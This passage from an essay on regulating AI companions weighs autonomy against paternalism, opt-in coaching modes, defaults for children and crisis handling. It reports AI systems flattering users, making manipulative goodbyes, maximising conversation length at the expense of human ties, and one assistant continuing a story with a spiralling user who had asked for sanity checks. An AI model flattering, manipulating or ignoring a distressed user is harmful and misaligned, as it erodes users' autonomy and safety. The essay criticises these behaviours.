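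| Measure | Effect on autonomy | Effect on connection |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Helps users know what they are talking to and prompts minors to stop | Little direct protection |
| China's December 2025 draft | Makes leaving easier, but gives guardians and providers more control | Protects human contact from deliberate replacement |
| EU action on addictive design | Protects users' ability to stop | Little direct protection |

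Most of these measures protect autonomy, probably because legislators can more easily define what makes a product hard to leave than what counts as neglecting a friendship. The Chinese draft is the exception because it treats human relationships as something a product may damage. However, it would be hard to prove that a company intended its product to replace those relationships, because a system can learn to do so by maximising conversation length.

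Disclosure and reminders may do less than legislators hope. Labelling replies as AI-generated didn't significantly weaken the effect of flattery in experiments by Cheng et al. A reminder after two or three hours would rarely interrupt the surveyed social AI users, who averaged about 47 minutes a day. A rule against manipulative goodbyes would apply to every conversation without requiring the government to decide how much company anyone should have.

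Laws that apply to everyone can solve problems that one user's settings can't, such as the pressure to stay on an app because friends do. Australia's minimum age for social media is an attempt at this, but so far most underage children have stayed on the apps.

### The paternalism objection and an opt-in mode

All these approaches let some people influence how others live. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good, and the objection to it is strongest when people disagree about what that good is. An assistant that tries to increase Nadia's social contact might treat her quiet evenings in April as a problem. If it also sounds kind and knows her well, she may struggle to tell its opinion from her own.

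In the opt-in wellbeing mode described by Anderson and colleagues, the user sets the balance by choosing whether the assistant acts as a concierge, who obeys her, a collaborator, who thinks with her, or a coach, who challenges her. She can change the role at any time and can overrule the assistant. The company has to state whether each mode aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and the assistant has to base any disagreement on her own goals or on evidence.

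This is a good reply for an adult who knows what she wants help with. Choosing a coach gives permission to be influenced, a kind of wish that Carroll and colleagues' model couldn't directly express. The proposal also compares well with existing assistants. An assistant trained to please people already embodies a view of what is good for them, but doesn't tell them so.

The right to override is harder to apply when a person disagrees with her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and afterwards tells it to help her order some. Her original request was pointless if she can override it instantly, but otherwise the assistant is enforcing a wish she no longer has. A short delay, like those in the experiment on time limits, would be a sensible compromise. Alice could choose its length when she made the original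 request, and she could still override that request once the delay had passed.

Anderson and colleagues also cite research linking self-focused attention to depression and attention to others to higher wellbeing. They use it to argue that choices guided only by self-interest don't necessarily improve people's lives. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show that Nadia should go out tonight. If a company builds such a view into its coach, it should include the view in the mode's stated aims, so that people who want different coaching can decline.

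### Defaults, children and people in crisis

Users who don't turn on an opt-in mode keep the default. If 3% of users turn on a mode that improves their wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as leaving Facebook for a month, average wellbeing across all users rises by only 0.003 standard deviations. The people who most need an assistant to challenge them may also be the least likely to ask for one. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people, and want these choices audited too.

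Making the wellbeing mode the default would reach more people, but it would also give them coaching they hadn't asked for. A company could instead ask every new user to pick a role, with none preselected and the aims of each stated in a sentence. Settings that encourage social contact could expire after a few months unless the user renewed them, so Nadia wouldn't still be following her September plan in April. For people who skip the question, the safest default is probably one that avoids deception, flattery and pressure to stay, which would leave them free to be sociable or solitary.

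The proposal raises a different problem for children, because it relies on the user to judge which role suits her and when to overrule the AI. A 12-year-old can pick the concierge and override every objection. Parents can choose for her, as the Chinese draft would have required for companions, but the Snapchat figures suggest that many won't. Some parents will also choose badly. The gay teenager in a small town might lose the people he talks to most openly if his parents had to approve them. There is therefore a good case for strong protections on every child's account, whether or not a parent acts, and for giving teenagers more control as they get older. Blocking late-night notifications and manipulative replies to a child's goodbye would restrict the product far more than it would restrict the child's choices.

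In a crisis, a user's right to override the assistant can protect choices she hasn't properly considered. A person who hasn't slept for three nights and believes she has made a world-changing discovery may dismiss every doubt the assistant raises. Anderson and colleagues suggest a gradual response. The assistant could slow the conversation, point out the pattern and ask whether she wants it to take a different role, then encourage her to contact someone if things get worse. If she might kill herself, it should help her reach a person even if she has asked it not to. Few people would call that objectionable paternalism, because she may be unable to make a considered choice that night and her death would rule out any later ones.

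In such cases, a user's wishes and safety don't always conflict. In one press report that Anderson and colleagues cite, a user who was spiralling asked the assistant for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but it continued the story they had been building. Respecting his request would have meant slowing down. Companies also can't count on their models to recognise a crisis every time. In OpenAI's tests, the share of replies about suicide that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder. The test conversations may be harder than ordinary ones, so the real failure rate could be lower than 9%.

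People who know they are at risk could give their assistant instructions in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder might tell it, while she is well, that if she mentions sleeping less than four hours a night, it should stop encouraging new projects and suggest she call her brother. If she later ordered it to forget the arrangement, it could wait a day before doing so. It would then be following a plan she made and sending her to a person she chose.
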